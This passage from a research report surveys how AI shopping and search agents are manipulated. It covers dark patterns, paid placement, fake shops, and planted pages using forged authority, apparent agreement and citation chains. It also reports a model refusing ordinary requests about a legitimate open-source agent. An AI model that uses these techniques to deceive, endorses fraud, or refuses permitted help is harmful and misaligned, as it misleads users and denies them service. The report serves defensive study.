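*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tests the newest models in any of these experiments. The researchers built nine simulated marketplaces that favour some products over others in eight ways. Some are dark patterns, such as pre-selected extras and fees that appear late, and others are ordinary commercial practices, such as sponsored placement. Prices and product descriptions are never false, so an agent that looks hard enough can always find the truth.

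Each task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. Across five model families, agents bought it 78.6% of the time when the marketplace was neutral and 17.3% when all eight kinds of steering were active. Even the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. An agent that bought a decent second choice counted as failing, so these figures don't measure how often agents fell into traps. The test also used all eight methods at once, which makes it a stress test rather than an estimate of how agents fare on real sites.

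The results nevertheless contradict the idea that stronger models are easier to manipulate. In the simulated general store with steering active, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product at low reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. Part of that improvement could come from better shopping ability rather than better resistance to steering. The effect of reasoning effort is clearer. High effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score under steering from 51.7% to 90.0%. This must be a gain in resistance, because the model already bought the best product every time at low effort in the neutral version of the store.

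More reasoning didn't help when the agent stopped searching too early. In a harder version, each search returned 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort found the best product in 90% of runs when the marketplace was neutral. With steering active, it never bought that product in 50 attempts because it stopped on the first page every time. This behavior doesn't fit the economic argument, which relies on agents searching widely because searching takes them little effort.

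Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 afterwards, while purchases rose from none to 48. Being easier to find can't account for most of that increase, so the slot itself must have changed how the agents judged the product. A seller could therefore get agents to buy a product by paying for position, without improving it or lying about it.

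### Warnings, rules and checks

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. When Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the instructions of four agents, the average trap rate fell by 12 percentage points to about 63%, still twice the human rate. Hints of bad intent in the web address had no effect. The open model GLM-4.5V was trapped 65% of the time on a site whose address indicated that it was trying to trick visitors, and 67% of the time on one with an innocent name.

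A guardrail model, which inspects the page and warns the agent what to avoid, seemed to work better, bringing the average down to about 46%. For urgency and social proof, its warnings included an instruction to pick any product without the suspicious message. That rule avoids the trap, but it would also reject the best product if the seller had put a countdown timer next to it. The experiment also assumed a perfect detector and always supplied the right warning. When the researchers tested four models as detectors, the models detected the dark pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks. Detecting dark patterns can also be an agent's whole job, as in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), which tests agents on data brokers' websites.

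Specific instructions helped only somewhat more than general ones. When Ersoy and colleagues told agents which dark pattern was on the site and how to avoid it, the agents still fell for it 43% of the time.

In WebDecept, Shi and colleagues told agents to check before paying that the cart held only what the user wanted and that the total added up. With these rules, GPT-5.1 accepted unwanted items in 11% of cases instead of 100%, but it completed the purchase in only 9% of those tasks, down from 53%. It sometimes removed the item and finished the order, but evidently not often. The rules did not help it notice totals inflated by 20%, although it caught more inflated totals when they were 50% or 100% too high.

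An abandoned order is a nuisance for the user, but as the break-even example showed, lost sales push a florist to drop the ticked box. The agents that abandon orders may therefore help other shoppers most, although most customers would not choose to pay for that behaviour.

Building checks into the agent's working process has produced better results than telling it to be careful. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. In the general store, these changes raised the share of best purchases by GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, from 11.7% to 66.7%. With similar advice in its instructions instead, the share was 30.0%. In the harder version with 2,112 products, Sol's share rose from 0% to 80.0% with the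 checks, compared with 13.3% with written advice.

Most of the gain in the harder version came from the checking tool, which reached 66.7% without the written requirements. The process made Terra's runs about 2.6 times as long in the general store. The process also depends on a capable model. With it, the open model Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product in 4.2% of runs, and in 22.9% after the researchers trained it on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol.

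Training can also target deceptive interfaces. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) combined guidance drawn from past failures with training that penalized some mistakes more than others. On a benchmark of 1,407 scenarios, this cut the agent's susceptibility by 53.8% without reducing its task performance. An agent trained this way may still meet tricks unlike those in its training, particularly if websites start designing them for agents.

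### Human supervision

Several commercial agents ask the user to watch them work or to approve important steps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied whether this helps. Tang, Chen and colleagues first ran six agents, using models from 2024 and 2025, on 16 websites with one dark pattern each. All six avoided the urgency, social proof and shaming tricks, a result closer to SusBench's than to DECEPTICON's.

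When agents avoided dark patterns, it was often by luck. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 patterns. GPT-4o avoided an emotionally manipulative offer because it took the first item at a reasonable price, and its reasoning never mentioned the manipulation. Agents also sometimes noticed a dark pattern but didn't avoid it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both saw a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information and left it ticked because unticking it wasn't part of the task.

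OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask the user at the other five. Twenty-two people then each did half of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other half by watching recordings that they could let run or stop. Supervised runs avoided ten of the dark patterns more often than people working alone did, four equally often and two less often. For harmful default settings, the avoidance rate was 33% for people working alone and 80% for supervised runs. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

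Supervisors often succeeded by stopping the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They were no better at noticing dark patterns, and reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator selected and missed what the site was doing with the others.

The five dark patterns that supervisors let through most often were the same five at which Operator had stopped to ask the user. When a site made an optional account look compulsory, only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone. One participant explained that some websites require a login before a visitor can post. Asking the user therefore works poorly for tricks that people accept as normal, unless the agent also explains that the step is optional.

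## AI shopping agents, fake offers and fake shops

In the dark-pattern experiments, agents dealt with pages designed in advance. A buyer's agent may also deal with a seller's agent, which can answer questions and tailor an offer to the customer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft to see how well its customers would do.

### How the Magentic Marketplace works

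Each simulated customer has an agent that shops for them, and each business has an agent with access to its menu and prices. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. At the start, it has no information about which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents don't have the customer's budget. The larger of two versions had 100 customers and 300 invented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

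Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by the customer's utility, *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, which they set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, and the plate costs $11 on average, so the order is worth $22. A restaurant that has both and charges $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. One that charges $8 but has no music leaves the customer $8 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these amounts over all purchases.

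In one condition, the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. They did better than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement, so they found good prices as well as suitable restaurants. This supports part of the hopeful argument, since the agents asked about details the directory didn't list and used the answers to buy well.

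The results were worse when agents had to search. The commercial models still did better than a buyer who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. But longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases as a result. According to the economic argument, an agent should gain from comparing fifty florists, but these agents did best when the search returned only three businesses.

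### Why fast replies beat good offers

The agents also strongly preferred the first offer to arrive. Across the models, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, more than any other competitive factor they measured. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

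These ratios compare early offers with late ones, and don't measure how much quality an agent would give up for speed. If three offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. That may be why models that favored early offers could still get close to the best possible welfare with only three well-matched businesses to choose from. On a long list with many unsuitable businesses, the first reply is less likely to be good. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the fall in welfare.

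A market that rewards speed can put honest sellers at a disadvantage, because an honest answer can take longer. Suppose an agent asks several florists whether they can deliver peonies today. An honest florist may have to check the stock and the driver's schedule, while a dishonest one can say yes at once. If nine in ten agents accept the first suitable offer, a florist that replies second is competing for the remaining tenth, however fresh its peonies are. Speed doesn't always favour liars, since a florist with good stock software could reply quickly and truthfully. But rewarding speed still weakens the incentive the economic argument depends on, because florists would gain more from replying faster than from selling better flowers.

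A marketplace could probably remove much of the advantage of arriving first by collecting offers for a minute and passing them on together. Agents could then no longer choose by arrival time, though they might favour the offer listed first.

### False claims in business descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also tested six versions of a business's description. One was honest, for comparison. The other five each used a different tactic: fake credentials, invented popularity and reviews, scare stories about competitors, a basic prompt injection, and a stronger injection that imitated an emergency warning.

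| Model | Effect of fake credentials, fake popularity and scare stories | Effect of prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often sent it every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B (open models) | More payments, especially after fake credentials or popularity claims | Often sent it every payment |

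Fake claims of popularity had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Microsoft's market, although they usually worked on the same model in DECEPTICON. The likely reason, as in SusBench, is that the requests were specific. Customers wanted particular dishes and amenities, and a claim about thousands of happy diners was irrelevant to both.

The result is only partly reassuring, because none of the five tactics involved lying about the dish, price or amenity the customer had asked for. An agent can ignore an irrelevant boast by sticking to its instructions, but this doesn't help when the customer wants live music and a restaurant falsely claims to have it, because the offer then appears to meet the instructions.

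### Positions, badges and reviews

Many users will give their agents much vaguer requests. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products and asked them to choose a good one for a typical person. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight types of product, including staplers and toothpaste. For each type, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately from the quality of the product.

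The analysis used a conditional logit, a statistical model in which each feature multiplies the odds that an agent picks a product. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop multiplied the odds by about 2.9. If the agent would pick a product 10% of the time without the badge, the odds are 1 to 9. The badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a probability of about 24%. The table applies the same calculation to the other published estimates.

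| Change to a product that the agent picks 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Label saying that only a few remain | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

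The first two rows support the hopeful argument. Agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as adverts, and the claim of scarcity either had no clear effect or made a purchase less likely. But a seller usually pays for a sponsored listing to get a better position, and position mattered more than the label. On the same estimates, moving a product to the top row with a "Sponsored" label would raise the 10% to about 25% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for GPT-4.1, but only to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues similarly found that agents began buying an inferior product after it moved into a sponsored slot.

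The ratings matter most for honesty because sellers can fake the reviews behind them. With an extra 0.1 stars, a seller could charge about a third more without losing sales to agents using Claude Sonnet 4, and 67% more with GPT-4.1, which is about $20 more on a $30 bouquet. The agents saw only one page and couldn't check whether a rating was genuine. The experiment measures how much a successful fake would earn, but it doesn't show how often agents would detect one if they could investigate.

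Position mattered much less in Microsoft's market, where GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results. Allouah and colleagues still found strong position effects when they gave agents a plain text list, so the visual layout of the shop page doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps list order mattered less in Microsoft's market because the agents could then question the businesses, and the order of the replies influenced their choice instead. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference in the shop experiment.

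The position effects also varied by model. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, while an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. In a separate test, *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products a total of 1,980 times and never agreed on the top product. These differences make it harder for a seller to design one listing that manipulates every agent.

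AI shopping agents' errors also make the reward for a better product less dependable. In one of Allouah and colleagues' simpler tests, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a lower-rated one 28.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so in about 15% of cases, and failed to pick a slightly cheaper product in about 9%. Errors became rarer as the differences grew. A florist who lowers the price a little may therefore gain fewer orders from agents than the economic argument predicts.

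Sellers can also gain by changing only a product's description. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, using competitors' sales figures but without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the buying. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points. Rewriting like this could reduce sellers' need to deceive, but it also gives them a way to win sales without improving their products.

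### An obviously fake deal

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) reports a test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If every model made the same number of runs (684), the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

Claude Opus's result suggests that current technology can reliably reject this kind of fake, and that other developers could probably improve their models. But obvious fakes are the easiest to reject, and resistance to one kind of deception doesn't guarantee resistance to another, even among models from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation in Microsoft's market, but did badly on pop-ups and inflated totals in Shi and colleagues' tests.

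Manic showed the agents the fake deal, whereas an agent in real use would have to come across one first, so the 37% doesn't estimate how often real customers would lose money. That risk depends on both how often agents find fake shops and how often they treat them as genuine.

### Cloned shops in AI answers

In June 2026, National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, warned that AI search tools were recommending copies of real shops' websites. The copies took payment for goods that never arrived, and AI recommendations were bringing them hundreds of visitors a day. National Trading Standards based its warning, *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, on data from Ask Silver, a free service that checks suspicious websites and messages.

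Four of the five fake sites that National Trading Standards lists imitated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag brand. The company had gone into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next had absorbed it, so the brand no longer had an official website, though people still looked for one. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended the fake sites in reply to a question about popular Russell & Bromley bags. Looking for a brand's official shop is usually sensible, but here an agent would also have needed to know that the shop had closed. Marchal and colleagues want agents to have this kind of up-to-date knowledge.

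National Trading Standards says that criminals were "poisoning" the models, which means planting documents in their training data to create a hidden weakness. It cites a 2025 experiment in which a small number of documents was enough to do this, but offers no evidence that anyone had done it to ChatGPT. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot found the fake shops by searching the web, just as chatbots can find pages that researchers plant in controlled tests. The cause matters because a provider can quickly drop a fake shop from its search results, but removing a weakness from a trained model is harder.

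A broader survey suggests that the Russell & Bromley case wasn't a one-off. Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked three AI services where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Smaller brands were most likely to lose out to these sites.

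When an answer included a risky site, the chatbot recommended shopping there 57% of the time, made no comment 34% of the time, and warned the user only 9% of the time. If each service gave the same number of answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. That is a lot for such an ordinary question, though Podqi counts shops that sell knock-offs as risky, as well as those that send nothing. Podqi also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

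Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) cites a higher figure from Podqi, which found that more than 18% of answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". That category may be broader, but neither report explains the difference. In one example, Perplexity told users that a shop imitating the clothing brand Stussy was the brand's own site and the safest place to start for genuine goods. This false assurance is probably more persuasive from a service with no stake in the fraud than on the shop's own page.

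An AI system can pass on sales pressure too. *Cozy sweater, cold scam*, by the security company F-Secure, describes a test in which the tester told ChatGPT about a suspicious sweater advert seen on a news site and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its claims that the sweater was down from $199 to $59.99 and that only six were left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card for protection. This caution was useful, but ChatGPT presented the discount and the shortage as facts rather than as the seller's claims.

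### Documented losses and warnings

CBS News warned on 26 November 2026, the day before Black Friday, that AI shopping agents often can't distinguish real shops from convincing copies (*Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*). Focal News, which covered the same story, reported that the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November. The count shows that fake shops were online, but not that any agent had bought from them.

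The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction. Its entry *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes the Magentic Marketplace results as neither an incident nor a hazard, because no harm had occurred. The real-world reports come closer to showing harm, but most of them don't document a loss. National Trading Standards counts visitors to the fake shops, not victims or the money they lost. Podqi's survey covers answers rather than losses, and F-Secure's tester was investigating a suspected scam.

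In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, a writer describes losing $150 on a swimsuit after following an AI recommendation to a fake shop. The writer placed the order, as other users of AI search do. None of these reports documents an agent paying a fake shop on its own. Agents still place so few orders that such cases would be rare even if agents were easy to fool. Some cases may also go unrecorded, since victims who report a fake shop may not mention how they found it.

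The reports also do not establish that AI search is more dangerous than ordinary search. As Landymore points out, fraudsters can manipulate conventional search engines too. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both. One reason to expect worse results from chatbots, according to Landymore, is that they present a definitive answer and reveal little about how they reached it, so users may check less.

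Better detection may also discourage fake shops less than it discourages dark patterns. In the earlier break-even example, the florist's ticked box stopped paying once enough visitors noticed it and left, because the florist lost honest sales, which a fake shop doesn't have. Suppose AI recommendations bring a fake shop 300 visitors a day and 1% of them pay $80. The shop takes $240 a day, even though 99% of its visitors weren't fooled. AI has also made such shops cheaper to build. In the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, Charles Henderson of the cybersecurity firm Coalfire says the scam is the same but costs less to run on a broader scale.

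Careful agents would protect their own users, but a fake shop would remain profitable as long as a few people or weaker agents still paid. So stopping it is mainly a job for companies that can cut off its visitors or its money, such as search providers and payment companies. An AI provider whose agent recognises a fake shop could help other shoppers by reporting it to these companies.

Agents would also have to change the signs they use to spot fake shops. National Trading Standards advises shoppers to look for bad spelling and low-quality images, but the University of Virginia's article describes a fake site imitating the haircare brand Davines that had neither. The agency's other suggestions, such as checking the web address, the registered company and the payment methods, should stay useful for longer. These checks are tedious for a person buying one pair of shoes, but an agent could make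 them before every purchase.

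## Search agents and planted recommendations

The reports of cloned shops in AI answers don't show how many dishonest pages the same chatbots read and rejected. To measure that, researchers have to control what the agent reads. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, called SearchGEO. The researchers planted pages for invented products and services among real Google results and counted how often 13 language models recommended them.

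### Reading a page and endorsing it

A search agent that finds a planted page may ignore it, mention it as an example of marketing, or tell the user that the product is a good choice. Only the last is an endorsement, in which the agent presents the page's claim as its own advice. Earlier research on generative engine optimisation mostly measured visibility, meaning whether an answer cited or used a page, but a business gains little from being cited in a warning.

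SearchGEO counts a hedged recommendation as an endorsement, so the manipulator succeeds even when the agent advises the user to consider a supplement only after talking to a doctor. That seems fair, since the agent has still given the user the name of a fake product.

The 44 questions are split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the agent's first search returned up to ten results, with planted pages replacing the top one or top three real ones. Later searches on other topics returned only live web results. Chen and colleagues also ran every question without planted pages. No model recommended an invented product in any of those 572 runs, so the planted pages caused the endorsements.

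### Which manipulations worked

| Manipulation | What the agent found | Average attack success rate, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Text invisible to people that tells the agent what to recommend | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claims | Text invisible to people that presents false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading summary | A search summary that praises the product, above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
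| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an expert or institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparent agreement | Three different types of page that recommend the product without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden text almost never worked, probably because developers have trained models to distrust instructions in web pages. The three manipulations that worked supply false evidence instead of instructions and leave the agent to draw the conclusion, so resistance to prompt injection offers little protection against them.

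Success also varied by topic, with citation chains working in 66% of cases on consumer technology, 42% on law, 23% on health and 18% on finance. New apps appear all the time, so an unfamiliar app may be easier to believe in than an unfamiliar investment.

Across all six manipulations, the attack success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 0.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the same developer as Sonnet, endorsed the planted product in 12.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues warn that customers who choose cheaper models could get less safe ones without knowing it.

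Among the citation chains that didn't produce an endorsement, 15% still moved the answer noticeably towards the planted claim. The models also overestimated the credibility of their manipulated answers. On successful attacks in consumer technology, they rated their own answers 0.61 out of 1 for credibility on average, while an outside model that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers 0.30.

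### Why agents mistake variety for independence

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages looked like different sources that agreed, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, so the agent was responding to the number of sources that looked different. Moving the planted pages from the top of the results to the middle or bottom also made almost no difference, although position strongly affected the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested.

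Suppose an agent looking for a florist finds a review site, a forum thread and a local news article that all recommend the same shop. It starts out giving the shop a 20% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 4. An honest reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good florist as a bad one. How far the agent should change its mind depends on who wrote the three pages:

- Three customers wrote them after buying flowers separately. Each page triples the odds, which become 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.
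- One customer wrote the first page, and the other two repeat it. The odds triple only once, to 3 to 4, or 43%.
- The florist wrote all three. The florist would have written them however bad the flowers were, so they are no evidence at all and the probability should stay at 20%.

In every case, the agent finds three kinds of website, three names and three writing styles. It treats this variety as a sign that the sources are independent.

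SearchGEO doesn't show which kind of variety matters, because its agreeing pages differed in publisher, type and wording at once. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) separated some of these differences in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They gave four models short news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

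| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | Three differently worded reports from different outlets | Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smallest models accepted claims repeated in exact copies, largely because the copies carried the names of different outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Three exact copies had no statistically significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with one report, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings.

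Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every claim when a note explained that the copies shared a source, so at least one model could discount dependent evidence when told about it. It did less well when the note described differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, accepting 36% of the claims. A business that plants several pages recommending itself will not disclose that they share a source.

In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) found that adding publishers had no clear effect on how often agents accepted an unsupported claim. Agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrongly verified the claim in 75.0% of cases when one publisher presented three different reports and in 78.3% when several publishers did. This is weak evidence that agents resist false agreement, because in one of the two tasks they were already wrong every time with one publisher. But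 it suggests that extra publisher names may add little once the reports differ.

Asking several agents instead of one doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed still accepted rumours more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. The rate also stayed above half when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

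People make similar mistakes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites studies of the "illusion of consensus", in which people treat repeated reports from one source as wider support.

### Over-rejection and the limits of a low score

Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided every planted recommendation, partly because it often flagged results that looked coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini seemed to rely on its training data, running an average of only 1.4 searches per question.

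In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked the two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source personal agent, in ten situations where a bad choice could do serious harm. With no planted pages in the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten cases, and it didn't give a useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

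When three planted pages all recommended an invented add-on, Claude still refused all ten requests. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and supplied the command to install it. Existing knowledge had probably protected GPT-5.4-mini on familiar subjects such as password managers, but it had little knowledge of new add-ons.

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often Claude rejects honest products. The problem may be narrow, since Claude made no such errors in 11 clean tests on other software. In four of the situations, the researchers lowered the stakes by replacing the action with a read-only task, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped rejecting OpenClaw, though it still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four.

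Over-rejection weakens the economic argument for honest markets. An agent that rejects everything unfamiliar protects its user from fakes, but it also rejects an honest florist who opened last month, which benefits established sellers whether or not they are honest.

The 0% score also doesn't hold for every Claude model or every kind of question. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer agents on 120 shopping questions, using 72,039 real web pages mixed with pages for invented brands. They presented the same false claim in three increasingly convincing ways.

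| Presentation of the false claim | Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand | GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 30% | 33% |
| Claim inside a natural-looking guide or review | 39% | 48% |
| Claim with apparent support, such as ratings and certificates | 52% | 47% |

These rates cover only cases in which the agent saw the fake brand, and even "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. The results don't show that Claude has become easier to fool, because the models and questions differ from SearchGEO's. But some of the strongest models of mid-2026 often recommended products that didn't exist. Bi and colleagues call the underlying weakness a "corroboration trap". As the false claim gained apparent support, the ten agents' average score for recognising bad evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2.

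### Whether planted text reaches the agent

SearchGEO assumes that the manipulator has already got a page into the search results, which is often the hardest part. Its rates therefore apply only when an agent's search results include a planted page, and the rate over all searches would be lower. Another limit is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. This is less worrying because Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with every judgement in a sample, and when Claude rewrote some of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed.

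Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how often planted text gets through. A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. When the researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, the same discussion threads and videos kept turning up, even though the unpredictability of an agent's searches might seem to protect it. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, most often Reddit.

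The researchers then chose one such page per topic and added a sentence of about 13 words to its search summary, promoting an invented business or product. They changed the search results before the agent received them and posted nothing online.

| Agent | Received the altered text | Named the invented product, all reports | Named it, reports where the agent received the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
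| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%. When the agents received whole discussions, the planted passage made up at most 4% of them, but agents that received it still named the product in 30% to 53% of reports.

Naming a product is a weaker result than endorsing it, because a report could mention the product to warn against it. In the researchers' main example, though, the report called an invented restaurant in Austin "highly recommended". How often the planted text worked also depended on the topic. Agents that received it often named an invented roadside assistance service, but named an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30% of reports.

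After moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported similar manipulation in real life, Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions about supplements. The agent received the planted text for 21.5% of them and named a supplement that doesn't exist in 10% of its reports. That is much less than in the main test, but a bad supplement recommendation could do more harm.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to influence. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false content on real websites, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-written sites made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. A manipulated forum post therefore seems more likely to reach Gemini's reports, although an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

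Suppose people ask search agents for 1,000 reports a month on where to buy flowers in a city, and one planted forum comment gets a florist named in 30% of them. If 1% of those 300 reports lead to an order that earns the florist $20, the comment brings in $60 a month. It would earn nothing if moderators deleted it before search engines indexed it, but the florist could post another at almost no cost.

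### When the seller's own page misleads

Sellers can also mislead agents about real products by rewriting pages they control. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 600 shopping requests for six types of product, including baby monitors, office chairs and meeting transcription software. Each request came with a shortlist of products and a set of sources. The researchers picked products that suited the request less well than the best option and, for each one, rewrote one seller's page in 22 ways to promote it. All the other sources stayed truthful.

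For comparison, the researchers also wrote a truthful version of the page in the same format, keeping the product's main drawback. The table shows how often the agent put the promoted product in its top three. The figures for misleading pages are averages of the eight versions that most resembled real marketing.

| Model | Truthful page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with an evidence check before ranking |
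|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 13% | 91% | 73% |

These are fairly small open models, but the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash also went from 5% to 73%. In SearchGEO's cases with a single forged authority, the same model endorsed an invented product only 23% of the time. One misleading page probably had more effect in SafeGEO because the product was real and already on the shortlist, and the agent couldn't search for more information. A seller's page is also a natural place to look up what a product does.

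The most effective misleading page for Gemma and Qwen was a comparison that left out a relevant limitation and added wording that sounded like evidence. When the misleading page changed the evidence it cited, Gemma overlooked the product's main drawback in 54% of cases, compared with 7% when the evidence stayed the same.

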